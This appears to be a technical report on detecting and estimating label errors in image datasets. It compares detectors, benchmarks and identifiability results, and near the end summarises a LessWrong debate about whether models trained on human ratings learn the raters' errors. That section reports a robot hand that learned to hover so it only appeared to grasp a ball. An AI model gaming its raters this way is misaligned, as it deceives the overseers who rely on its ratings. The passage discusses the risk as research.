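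Researchers often test error detectors on flips they add themselves, because they know exactly which labels they changed. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023) tested their detector on both added errors and errors already in the data. In object detection, a label is a box around an object together with the object's class. For the first test, they wanted datasets with almost no existing errors, so they used handwritten letters pasted into photographs and driving scenes in clear daylight. They then corrupted 20% of the labels and scored the detector automatically.

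For the second test, they left the labels unchanged and checked the 200 most suspicious cases in each dataset by hand. In the driving scenes, they found 34 real errors, which the automatic test would have counted as false alarms. Precision in the second test ranged from 11.5% on a set of everyday photographs to 97% on a company's pictures of car parts, where they looked only for missing boxes. They could not calculate recall, because nobody knew how many errors the datasets contained.

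*Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a detector on deliberately added errors and then uses it to look for errors already in the data. The detector found real errors in several well-known image datasets, so what it learned from artificial errors carries over to real ones to some extent. However, the training probably treats the untouched labels as correct, including any that are wrong. If the original annotators made the same mistake throughout, the detector would learn to treat it as correct.

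The two goals can also require different scores. Zhu, Dong and Liu give an example with three classes. Suppose 60% of the labels around one photograph are "cat" and 40% are "dog", and its own label is "dog". Around a second photograph, 34% are "cat", 33% "dog" and 33% "fish", and its own label is "cat". If the most common class is the truth, only the first photograph has a wrong label. But a detector that ranks labels by their probability will flag the second one first, because 34% is less than 40%. Zhu, Dong and Liu therefore use a score based on all the probabilities. The simple ranking is still correct for finding new uniform flips, because the chance that a label is a flip then depends only on how common that label is among unflipped labels for similar inputs, and is higher for less common labels.

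### Why noisy labels do not reveal the flip rate

Goswami and colleagues distinguish finding the wrong labels from estimating how many there are. They regard the first as the more general problem, since anyone who knows which labels are wrong can count them. With an imperfect detector, though, the number of flags can be far off. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the exact relation in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*:

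Share of labels flagged = share of wrong labels × recall / precision

If only the new flips count as wrong, the share of labels flagged for B is 5% × 0.90 / 0.32, or 14%. This share equals the true error rate only when precision and recall are equal, because there are then as many false alarms as missed errors. Li and colleagues also ran their detector on CIFAR-100 without adding any flips. Early in training, it flagged 9% to 10% of the labels, largely because the model had not yet learned them.

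As the worked example showed, we can't tell from B's validation error of 14% how much of it comes from flips. A perfect model and unlimited data would not change this. Looking at each kind of photograph separately doesn't help when the ambiguity is spread evenly, because 14% of the labels on every kind are for the less likely class, whether the cause is ambiguity, flips or both. If the flip rate is below one half, the data show only that it is at most 14%.

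*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) states that nobody can estimate both the true class probabilities and the flip rates from noisy labels without an extra assumption. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) makes the same point by splitting one round of flips into two. If tired annotators made the first round and a bug made the second, the labels would look the same as if a single process had made all the flips.

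In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues gave conditions under which two-class data do have a unique solution. They were motivated by a problem in training particle classifiers. Neutron sources also emit gamma rays, so nobody can collect a pure sample of neutrons, and up to about half of the particles labelled as neutrons may be gamma rays.

The first condition is that the share of wrong labels among recorded cats and the share among recorded dogs add up to less than 100%. Otherwise, swapping the names of the two classes would explain the data equally well. The second is that neither class looks like a mixture that includes the other. Roughly, there must be some photographs that could only show a cat and some that could only show a dog.

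Under these conditions, of the solutions that fit the data, the one with the most noise is correct. When B's ambiguity is in one fifth of the photographs, that solution gives the true flip rate of 5%. When the ambiguity is spread evenly, the second condition fails, and the same method would give 14% because it would count all the ambiguity as flips. Oyen and colleagues also note that label noise cannot, in general, be distinguished from overlap between classes.

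When flip rates are unknown and may differ between classes, noisy labels determine the best classifier only if there are two classes and they are equally common, as Bakshi and Maity (2023) proved in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*. In their simulation of that case, a method that did not know the flip rates matched a classifier trained on the true labels once it had 2,500 examples. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap remained even in large samples. A developer cannot tell from the noisy labels whether the classes are equally common, because unequal flips change how common each class appears to be. The worked example avoided this problem by assuming that flips were equally common in both directions.

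Handling error rates that vary from one input to the next requires even stronger assumptions. *MIND* (2026) assumes that all errors follow a limited set of patterns and that the right label remains dominant in each. The second assumption does not hold for the pugs, because their right label never appears.

Some methods can still separate right labels from wrong ones without any clean data. Liu, Jin and Han (2026) present one in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*. They train classifiers on many random subsets of the data and score each example by the average error of the subsets that include it. A wrong label slightly raises the error of every subset it is in, so mislabelled examples get higher scores.

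The method removed most of the random flips in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But an unexpected label on an ambiguous photograph should raise the error in the same way. They also applied the method to CIFAR-10H, which has dozens of human votes for each photograph. They treated the voters' average uncertainty of 4.6% as noise and reduced it to below 0.9%. This may be useful for cleaning data, but the method doesn't distinguish flips from ambiguity.

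### What anchor points add

Anchor points are inputs whose true class is certain. If an expert is sure that a photograph shows a dog, a "cat" label on it cannot be due to ambiguity. Across many such photographs, the share labelled "cat" therefore estimates the flip rate for dogs. Photographs that definitely show cats give the rate for cats in the same way. With 500 photographs that definitely show dogs and a true flip rate of 5%, the estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

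This works only if labels on anchor points flip as often as other labels of the same class. Photographs that are easy for an expert are probably easy for annotators too, so if annotators make more mistakes on difficult photographs, the flip rate estimated from anchor points will be too low. A bug that flips labels regardless of the picture doesn't cause this problem.

When no expert is available, some methods use the model's confidence to pick an example whose class is treated as certain. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) describes one that ranks inputs by the model's confidence that they belong to a class and picks the one at the 97th percentile. If B's ambiguity is in one fifth of the photographs, an accurate model is 95% confident about the clear ones, which gives the correct flip rate of 5%. If the ambiguity is spread evenly, the model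 is never more than 86% confident, and the method wrongly puts the flip rate at 14%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels instead. They train a model on the noisy labels, run it on trusted examples of each class, and average its predicted probabilities. If the average probability of "cat" on trusted dogs is 10%, they estimate that 10% of dogs are mislabelled as cats. The estimate assumes that the recorded label depends only on the input and not separately on the true class, which is always true when the data are fully separable.

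They compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the labels trusted and flip rates from 0% to 100%. For uniform noise, the average test error was 9.1% with the anchor method and 9.0% with trusted labels. When all flips from a class went to one other class, the average error was 38.6% with the anchor method and 6.6% with trusted labels. Much of that gap probably comes from flip rates above 50%, where most examples of a class have the wrong label and only outside information can correct them.

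Anchor points can also show whether noise is uniform or class-conditional. With images that are certainly cats and images that are certainly dogs, one could estimate the flip rate for each class and compare the two. The test by Poyiadzi and colleagues instead uses inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class, partly because the usual formula for the uncertainty of a model's prediction fails at probabilities of 0 and 1.

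Let α be the share of dogs mislabelled "cat" and β the share of cats mislabelled "dog". If a photograph is equally likely to show either animal, the chance that it is labelled "dog" is (1 − α + β)/2. This stays at 50% only if α and β are equal. If annotators mislabel 10% of dogs and no cats, it falls to 45%.

Averaging the model's predictions for several such inputs makes the test more powerful, and their true probabilities need only be close to 50%. Random photographs can't replace them, because their average probability depends on the true proportion of dogs, which can't be determined from the noisy labels. The test can't measure the flip rate, because if both labels flip at the same rate, the chance stays at 50% whether that rate is 5% or 30%.

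### Why a learned systematic error looks normal

Detectors that flag improbable labels often rank them by the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a label. Schubert and colleagues proved that this works for uniform flips in data like A, where the input determines the correct label. If the flip rate is moderate and the model has learned accurately how common each label is, nearly all wrong labels have a higher loss than right ones. With 5% flips in A, the loss is about 0.05 for a right label and 3.0 for a flipped one.

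Suppose A contains 10,000 photographs, including 500 of pugs that are all labelled "cat", and the bug then flips 5% of all labels. It changes 25 of the pug labels back to "dog", which is correct, and leaves the other 475 as "cat".

| Photographs | Number | Recorded label | Loss | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other animals, not flipped | 9,025 | Right | 0.05 | No |
| Other animals, flipped | 475 | Wrong | 3.0 | Yes |
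| Pugs labelled "cat" | 475 | Wrong | 0.05 | No |
| Pugs flipped to "dog" | 25 | Right | 3.0 | Yes |

A pug labelled "cat" has the same low loss as a correctly labelled spaniel. The detector finds all 500 flips and flags nothing else, so it would get a perfect score on a test with artificial flips. For finding wrong labels, however, its precision is 95% and its recall is only 50%. Deleting the flagged examples would make the pug problem slightly worse, because it would remove the only 25 correctly labelled pugs.

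The outcome depends on what share of the pugs have the wrong label. If only 30% of them were labelled "cat" before the flips, "dog" would still be the more likely label. The wrong labels would have a higher loss than the right ones, about 1.1 compared with 0.4, so they would look like the unexpected labels in C. If more than half of the pugs are labelled "cat", the right labels have the higher loss and look suspicious instead.

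Random flips can also have a low loss if the model memorises them. A common remedy is to score each label with a model that did not train on it. Li and colleagues do this when they test confident learning, the method that Northcutt's team used for its audit. They divide the data into four parts and score each part with a model trained on the other three. If a spaniel is wrongly labelled, the model scoring it has not trained on that label, so it predicts "dog" based on the other spaniels. This doesn't help with the pugs, because the other three parts also contain pugs labelled "cat".

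Finding such errors requires outside knowledge, but sometimes only a little. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* starts from mistakes that a person has noticed, such as those involving sports teams in CoNLL, and ranks the training examples by their estimated contribution to those mistakes. In a test on a corrected version of CoNLL with random and systematic errors added, the ranking helped find the labels behind a specific kind of mistake.

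## CIFAR photographs: how well software finds random flips and human mistakes

The precision ceilings for A, B and C assume exact probabilities, but real detectors must estimate them, usually from the faulty labels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are useful for measuring how well detectors work with these estimates. Each dataset has 50,000 training photographs, with 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. Researchers can flip the original labels at random or use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain crowdworkers' labels for the same photographs. Because the photographs are identical, any difference in a detector's results must come from the labels.

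Three crowdworkers labelled each photograph in CIFAR-10N. Li and colleagues report that 17.2% of a single worker's labels are wrong, counting a label as wrong if it differs from the original one. The "aggregate" labels use the majority answer, and 9.0% of them are wrong. The "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever at least one worker gave one, and 40.2% of them are wrong. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per photograph, and 40.2% of those are wrong too.

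If the three workers had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been wrong on less than 8% of the photographs, and at least one worker would have been wrong on about 43%. The actual figures were 9% and 40%, so the workers made mistakes on the same photographs slightly more often than they would have by chance.

### How detectors score a label

One family of detectors tracks a network's predictions during training. Networks usually learn common patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so for a while the network classifies a mislabelled cat as a cat. Suppose a cat is labelled "dog", and at three points in training the network gives "dog" a probability of 10%, 20% and then 90%, and "cat" 80%, 70% and then 10%. The final prediction matches the wrong label, but "cat" still has the higher average over the three points, 53% to 40%, so a detector that uses the average can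 flag the label.

The score can be the loss, which depends only on the probability of the recorded label, or a margin, which compares that label with its strongest rival:

Margin = log(average probability of the strongest rival) − log(average probability of the recorded label)

For the mislabelled cat, the margin is 0.29, and a positive margin means that another class looks more likely. Using the margin avoids the mistake in the earlier three-class example, where a correct label with a probability of 34% looked more suspicious than a wrong one with 40%. Another class was more likely only in the case of the wrong label, so only that label has a positive margin.

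A different approach compares each photograph with its neighbours. The 2022 detector by Zhu and colleagues uses a network trained without the faulty labels to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, its features. It then finds the ten neighbours with the most similar features and flags the photograph's label if a different one is most common among them. It repeats this check 21 times with slightly altered copies of the photographs and keeps the flags that appear in more than half of the rounds. Another version ranks the labels in each class by how well they agree with the neighbours' labels and flags an estimated number from the bottom.

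Using more neighbours would outvote random flips more reliably, but more distant neighbours are more likely to belong to another class. This is a serious limit even with ten neighbours. Using features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, Zhu and colleagues found that a photograph and all ten neighbours truly belonged to the same class for 64% of photographs in CIFAR-10 but only 20% in CIFAR-100.

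### Confident learning, worked through

The best-known detector is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang put into its present form in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the recorded labels and predicted probabilities, so it works with any classifier. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning the model that scores a photograph did not train on it.

Here is an example with eight photographs.

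| Photograph | Label | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.75 | 0.25 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.65 | 0.35 | cat |
| 7 | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | neither |
| 8 | cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |

The method first sets each class's threshold to the average probability of that class among the photographs that carry its label. For "dog" this is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.30) / 4 = 0.75, and for "cat" it is 0.50. A photograph then counts as a dog if its probability of "dog" is at least 0.75, and as a cat if its probability of "cat" is at least 0.50. If it meets both thresholds, it counts as the class with the higher probability. The method records the results in a count table.

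| | Counted as cat | Counted as dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cat" | 2 | 1 |
| Labelled "dog" | 1 | 3 |

Photographs 4 and 8, which are off the diagonal, are the suspected errors. A detector that flagged every disagreement between model and label would also flag photograph 7, because the model gives "dog" a probability of 60%. But the model is usually much more confident about dogs, so confident learning does not flag it. The separate thresholds for each class correct for the model being more confident about some classes than others.

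To estimate the error rate, the method scales each row up to the number of photographs with that label. One of the three counted "cat" labels looks wrong, which scales to 1.33 of the 4 "cat" photographs. Adding the one suspicious "dog" label gives 2.33 out of 8, or 29%. In larger datasets, the table also shows which classes people confuse. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled as the broader class "projectile".

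Under certain conditions, confident learning provably finds every error exactly, even if the probabilities it uses are somewhat off. One condition is that errors depend only on the true class. The method fails on a large collection of scanned documents with systematic errors, which this report discusses later.

### A benchmark with a fixed number of flags

Detectors are hard to compare when some flag many more labels than others. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) solved this by making every detector flag exactly as many labels as are wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong, each detector flags the 20% it finds most suspicious. They then measured each detector's miss rate, the share of wrong labels it did not flag. With 20% of labels wrong, a detector that picks at random would miss 80% of them. For every wrong label a detector misses, it flags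 one correct label instead, so precision and recall both equal 100% minus the miss rate.

They tested 25 versions of detectors in 17 settings. The table gives miss rates for three of them on CIFAR with a small nine-layer network. In the paired flips, a fifth of each class's labels are changed to one fixed other class.

| Labels | Share wrong | Loss at the end of training | Margin of averaged probabilities | Confident learning (count table) | Random picks |
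|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 23.8% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 50% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 12.4% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, paired flips | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 23.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 52.5% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 27.8% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 20% | 12.6% | 9.5% | 39.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 50% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 18.4% | 50% |
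| CIFAR-100, paired flips | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 44.6% | 80% |

The most reliable detector averaged the probabilities over training and then took the margin, a combination nobody had tried before. It had the lowest miss rate on both sets of CIFAR-10N labels. In several other settings a different detector did slightly better, but no single detector did so in all of them. On CIFAR-100 with paired flips, using the margin instead of the loss, both measured at the end of training, cut the miss rate from 49% to 30%. Averaging over training cut it to 18%.

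Confident learning normally determines how many labels to flag, so fixing that number in advance puts it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore also ran a comparison in which both methods used the number that confident learning determined. The averaged margin still missed fewer errors. With 20% uniform flips on CIFAR-10, it missed 14% of them and confident learning missed 24%. On the aggregate labels, the figures were 45% and 55%.

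They also tested whether detectors need out-of-sample predictions, and found that using them made the margin worse in most settings. When they averaged the margins themselves over training, out-of-sample predictions raised the miss rate on CIFAR-100's paired flips from 22% to 35%. They suggest this is because each model has less data to learn from, and because scores from different models may not be comparable. Out-of-sample predictions did help on three tabular datasets where the network had memorised many wrong labels, but only for detectors that used a single point in training. Averaging over training dealt with the memorisation better and needed only one training run.

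### Why a higher error rate can lower the miss rate

The averaged margin missed 23% of the errors in the aggregate labels and 13% of those in the worst labels, which contain more than four times as many errors. The lower miss rate doesn't mean that the errors in the worst labels are easier to recognise.

In 10,000 aggregate labels, about 900 are wrong and 9,100 are right. The detector has only 900 flags, and a small fraction of the 9,100 right labels is enough to take up many of them. In 10,000 worst labels, there are about 4,000 flags and only 6,000 right labels to compete for them. Because misses and false alarms are equal in number, the relation is exact:

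Miss rate = share of right labels flagged × (number of right labels / number of wrong labels)

By this formula, the detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of the correct labels in the aggregate set and 8.5% in the worst set, where its miss rate was lower.

A detector of constant quality would show about the same drop. Suppose its scores for right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres 2.5 standard deviations apart. Under the benchmark's rule, it would miss 28% of the errors when 9% of the labels are wrong, and 13% when 40% are wrong. Miss rates are therefore comparable only between datasets with similar error rates. On CIFAR-10, the worst labels can be compared roughly with the uniform flips, because their 40% error rate lies between the two flip rates tested. The averaged margin missed 7.2% of flips at 20% and 5.7% at 50%, so it would probably miss about 6% at 40%, which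 is half the share of human mistakes it missed.

### Ranking errors and counting them

Li and colleagues used the AUC, a measure that does not depend on the error rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They compared confident learning with their own method, the label-swap audit, which needs only a single finished model and its training data.

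The audit is for models that have already memorised their wrong labels. It calculates how each weight in the network would have to change to fit a given label better. Once the network has memorised a label, the size of this change is almost zero, so the audit uses only how the change is spread over the weights. A cat labelled "dog" gives a spread unlike that of either typical cats or typical dogs. The audit relabels each photograph as the closest other class and flags it if the new label fits better than the recorded one.

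The share of labels that a method flags is also its estimate of the error rate. These results come from a sample of 5,000 training photographs, so the true error rates differ slightly from those of the full datasets.

| Labels | Truly wrong | AUC, confident learning | AUC, label-swap audit | Estimate, confident learning | Estimate, label-swap audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 20.3% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 20.5% | 19.4% |
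| CIFAR-10, uniform flips | 58.4% | 0.984 | 0.995 | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 8.3% | 0.989 | 0.958 | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, single worker | 16.5% | 0.991 | 0.972 | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 0.967 | 0.965 | 34.3% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 19.7% | 0.994 | 0.993 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform flips | 60.4% | 0.967 | 0.993 | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 0.925 | 0.912 | 34.7% | 19.2% |

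Both methods rank labels well, and neither is clearly ahead. The audit works under harder conditions, because the finished networks predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels they were trained on. Comparing predictions with labels would therefore have found almost nothing. The audit took 14 seconds on one graphics card, while confident learning needed four more training runs and about 23 minutes.

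Counting wrong labels is harder than ranking suspect ones. Both methods underestimated the rate of human mistakes every time, and on CIFAR-100N the audit's estimate was less than half the true rate. Of the labels the audit flagged, 96% were wrong, so it is more useful for choosing labels to check than for estimating how many are wrong. Confident learning's estimate was closer on CIFAR-100N, but only 84% of its flags were correct. Its precision and estimate imply that it found about 70% of the errors, compared with 45% for the audit. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* also describes confident learning as giving up recall for precision, on medical images.

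A much simpler estimate was more accurate on CIFAR-100N. After two passes through the training data, the network's predictions differed from 42.0% of the labels, close to the true error rate of 41.3%. The close match was partly luck, because a network's predictions at this stage also differ from about 9% of the original CIFAR-100 labels. Many of the mismatches on CIFAR-100N were probably false alarms that offset missed errors.

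### How well the features separate the classes

High precision is harder to reach when few labels are wrong, but it also depends on the dataset. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, flipped labels uniformly in three image datasets and ran confident learning on each. With 5% of the labels flipped, its precision was 96% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 53% on CIFAR-10 and 25% on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. It found 97%, 94% and 83% of the flips, respectively. Some of the false alarms on ImageNet-100 were surely real errors in the original labels, but only a very large number of such errors could explain the whole difference in precision.

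Fang and colleagues' own detector combines the disagreement among neighbours with the distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, then divides the images into a clean group and a suspicious group. At a flip rate of 10%, its precision was 99% on MNIST, 69% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on ImageNet-100, and it found at least 96% of the flips in each dataset. They conclude that the difficulty of detection depends on how well the learned features separate right labels from wrong ones, and not only on how low the error rate is.

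The precision of their detector still depends on the error rate. On MNIST, it fell from 99% when 10% of labels were flipped to 59% when 5% were. The method always divides the data into two groups, so when there are few flips, it also puts difficult but correctly labelled pictures in the suspicious group. On ImageNet-100, it flagged about 20% of the correct labels when 5% of all labels were flipped, and only 3% when 40% were.

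Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of the features by testing them all on the same labels, an earlier set of human labels for CIFAR-10, about 16% of them wrong. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. With features from a network trained only on CIFAR-100 photographs, the neighbour method scored 60%. The score rose to 87% with CLIP's features and to 98% with features from a network trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. Nobody would have that last network in practice, but the comparison shows that most of the missed mistakes were recognisable in principle.

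This probably also explains why confident learning did much better in Li and colleagues' tests than in Pickler and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues used larger networks pretrained on ImageNet. When about 20% of CIFAR-10 labels were flipped uniformly at random, confident learning missed 3% of the flipped labels with these networks and 24% with the nine-layer network.

### Whether artificial flips flatter detectors

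Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results provide the most closely matched comparison of artificial and real errors. Uniform flips made 20.3% of the labels wrong, and a single worker's mistakes made 16.5% wrong. The photographs, network and detectors were the same. The published precision and estimates imply that confident learning found 97% of the flips and 82% of the human mistakes, at almost the same precision. The audit found 94% of the flips and 68% of the human mistakes. The slightly lower error rate of the human labels can explain only a small part of these gaps, so tests with uniform flips do overstate how well detectors find human mistakes.

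Other artificial errors can be harder to find than human ones. Li and colleagues also changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to the label of one similar class, such as another kind of tree. Confident learning had an AUC of only 0.69 on these flips, compared with 0.93 on CIFAR-100N, which has nearly the same error rate. When 40% of a class has the same wrong label, a model can hardly give the right one a high probability. The audit still had an AUC of 0.94, slightly higher than on the human mistakes.

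Zhu and colleagues also tested artificial errors that depend on the picture, which were closer to human mistakes in how hard they were to detect. At an error rate of 40% on CIFAR-100, the ranking version of their neighbour method had an F1 of 74% on these errors and 75% on human mistakes. A test with uniform flips can also favour a detector that does badly on human mistakes. CORES, which trains on the faulty labels and filters out examples during training, had the highest F1 of any detector on CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform flips, at 92%, but its F1 on the human mistakes was 4%.

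The gap may be wider for the labelled boxes used in object detection. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four well-known datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging the class of each object. They treated the differences from the original labels as real errors and tested how well error-finding methods could detect them. The best method was a very simple one that takes all objects a model detects but the original labels do not confirm, and ranks them by the model's confidence. Its F1 ranged from 34% to 59%, and it beat three specialised methods on every dataset. One of the three, loss inspection, which Schubert and colleagues had tested on artificial errors, found 14% of the errors on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 7% of its flags were correct.

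Penquitt and colleagues infer a large gap between artificial and real errors from the good results in earlier papers, but they did not run the same detectors on artificial errors. Loss inspection had to use a different underlying model from the other detectors. Most of the errors were missing boxes, which CIFAR does not have. In COCO, another of the four datasets, 16,219 objects had no box and only 254 had the wrong class. A missing box leaves no label to check for improbability, so the model's confidence may be the best evidence. Some of the missing boxes were not mistakes under the original rules, because the annotators of KITTI, a set of street scenes, had deliberately left certain regions unlabelled.

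Guo studied real errors already in the datasets. One test selected the images in ImageNet's validation set that four models all got wrong. It selected 10.8% of the images, almost the same as the 11.1% that have wrong labels, so it comes close to the rule in Pickler and colleagues' benchmark. Of the selected images, 41% had a wrong label, so the test missed about 60% of the errors. ImageNet is much harder than CIFAR because it has 1,000 classes and many pictures that show several objects, so the type of error is only one reason for the high miss rate.

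About 80 of the 10,000 labels in CIFAR-10's own test set are wrong. A typical classifier in Guo's study disagreed with only 47% of these and predicted the same wrong label for the rest. A classifier that recognises the true class would disagree with every uniform flip. Some of the mislabelled photographs are probably so unclear that the original label was a reasonable guess, and a model may make the same guess. Combining many classifiers gave better precision but found few errors. The strictest combinations selected between 13 and 36 photographs, and about half of those had wrong labels.

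Detection fails most clearly where wrong labels are the majority. In one class of the clothing picture collection Clothing1M, Pickler and colleagues counted 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. Most of the detectors they tested did no better there than picking labels at random.

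## Image models trained on deliberately wrong labels

Most detectors fail when most of the labels are wrong, as the clothing pictures showed, but a model can sometimes still learn the correct labels. This can happen with enough training data if the wrong labels are scattered over many classes, because the correct label can then still be more common than any single wrong one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration.

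In most earlier experiments, researchers replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so adding noise also removed information. Rolnick and colleagues kept each training image with its correct label and added several copies of it with labels drawn at random from all the classes. They measured accuracy on test images with correct labels.

| Dataset | Noisy labels per clean one | Share of the right label | Share of each wrong label | Best accuracy |
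|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70%, counting five guesses per image |

The MNIST result is the most surprising, because the right label is only 1.1 times as common as each wrong one. On ImageNet, the random labels are spread over a thousand classes, so the right label is about 200 times as common as any wrong one. The type of network also mattered, as the simplest one, with a single layer, reached only 40% accuracy on the same MNIST data.

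Rolnick and colleagues tested whether the result arose because a network cannot memorise contradictory labels for the same image. They repeated the experiment with 2,500 clean MNIST labels and put every noisy label on a new image. Accuracy was essentially the same.

### What 20 noisy labels per clean one means

The noisy labels in these experiments are random, so some are right by chance. With ten classes and 20 noisy labels per clean one, each class gets an average of two noisy labels. The clean label brings the right class to three, so the right label is still the most common even though 18 of the 21 labels, or 86%, are wrong.

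Rolnick and colleagues used this ratio on MNIST to test noise that favours some wrong labels over others. The most common wrong labels were the digits a network most easily confuses with the right one in one version, the digits it confuses least in another, and randomly chosen digits in a third. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as common as the right one. It then fell to roughly 50%, as expected from choosing at random between the two labels.

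The noise does so little harm because most of it cancels out. A network learns in small steps, each based on an average over a batch of examples. In a batch of 128 with 20 noisy labels per clean one, about 6 labels are clean, and the other 122 push the network's weights in different directions. The noise cancels better in a larger batch, and accuracy improved as Rolnick and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

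This tolerance requires a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were 50. The total number of labels needed, clean and noisy, rose from 22,000 to 510,000.

Treating the labels as votes predicts this increase. With n clean labels and α noisy labels for each clean one, the right label leads by about n votes, while chance variation in the noisy votes grows with √(αn). If α is five times as large, n must also be five times as large to keep the lead equally clear. Rolnick and colleagues measured a slightly steeper rise. They also found that, for the same number of labels, clean labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

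### A dispute about errors in human ratings

The MNIST result later became evidence in an argument about AI safety. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and some of those ratings are wrong. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue on the forum LessWrong between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist asks why biased ratings should cause a catastrophe rather than a small loss of performance, when networks can learn digits from data with 20 noisy labels per clean one.

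The dialogue originally described 20 "wrong" labels for every correct one, with the correct label still slightly more common than any wrong one. A reader pointed out that this is impossible, because 20 wrong labels spread over nine classes average 2.2 per class, so at least one wrong label must be more common than the correct one. The author, who had misread a figure in the paper, then changed "wrong" to "noisy". The actual ratio is 18 wrong labels to 3 correct ones, or 6 to 1, and it must stay below 9 to 1 for the correct label to remain the most common.

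The argument continued in the comments. The pessimistic side relied on the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to predict their ratings will learn the errors too.

One commenter argued that the MNIST experiment fits Yudkowsky's point. The right label was never less common than a wrong one, and accuracy had dropped to about 50% when the two were tied. If a wrong label became more common than the right one, accuracy should fall towards zero. The commenter also explained why smaller biases do so little harm. If annotators label 20% of the ones as sevens, the network gives "seven" a probability of about 20% when shown a one. It still answers "one" because that label is the most probable, and accuracy depends only on the network's top answer.

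The network coped when many ones were labelled as sevens, so a regular, predictable error is not always dangerous. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as the noise increased, even though the right label remained by far the most common, so the most common label cannot fully explain accuracy. A shortage of data probably accounts for the fall, since Rolnick and colleagues found that accuracy on noisy ImageNet labels also rose with the number of clean labels.

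The commenters also disagreed about how closely digit classifiers resemble chatbots. The pessimists pointed to a robot hand that learned from human ratings to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. A system trained to earn high ratings can move towards the cases that raters get wrong, whereas a digit classifier has no influence on which digits it sees. The optimists answered that the robot had learned everything from ratings, while language models learn most of their abilities from ordinary text, and developers then penalise them for moving too far from what they learned there. The pessimists thought that learning from so much text would make it easier for models to exploit human mistakes.

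The two sides' views of what the MNIST experiment implies are compatible. A network can ignore a predictable error that affects a minority of similar examples, and will learn one that affects the majority. The experiment can't show which kind human ratings contain, because its noise depended at most on the digit's class and never on the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues limited their conclusions to noise not designed to do harm, and said that evaluation still requires expert-checked test sets. Both sides also cited experiments on language models trained on a weaker model's labels, which a later section covers.

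### How errors overturn the majority in one region

Oyen and colleagues turned the voting rule into a formula. Suppose that a share ε of the labels in each class are wrong, and that they are divided evenly among s wrong classes. Each wrong label then has a share of ε/s, and the right one has 1 − ε. The two are equal when

ε = s / (s + 1)

With nine wrong classes, the limit for uniform noise is 90% wrong labels. The MNIST training sets with 20 and 100 noisy labels per clean label were 86% and 89% mislabeled, just below that limit.

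Oyen and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 by changing labels to those of one, two or five visually similar classes. The table gives accuracy, measured against correct test labels, for networks trained with confident learning, which removes training examples that appear mislabeled.

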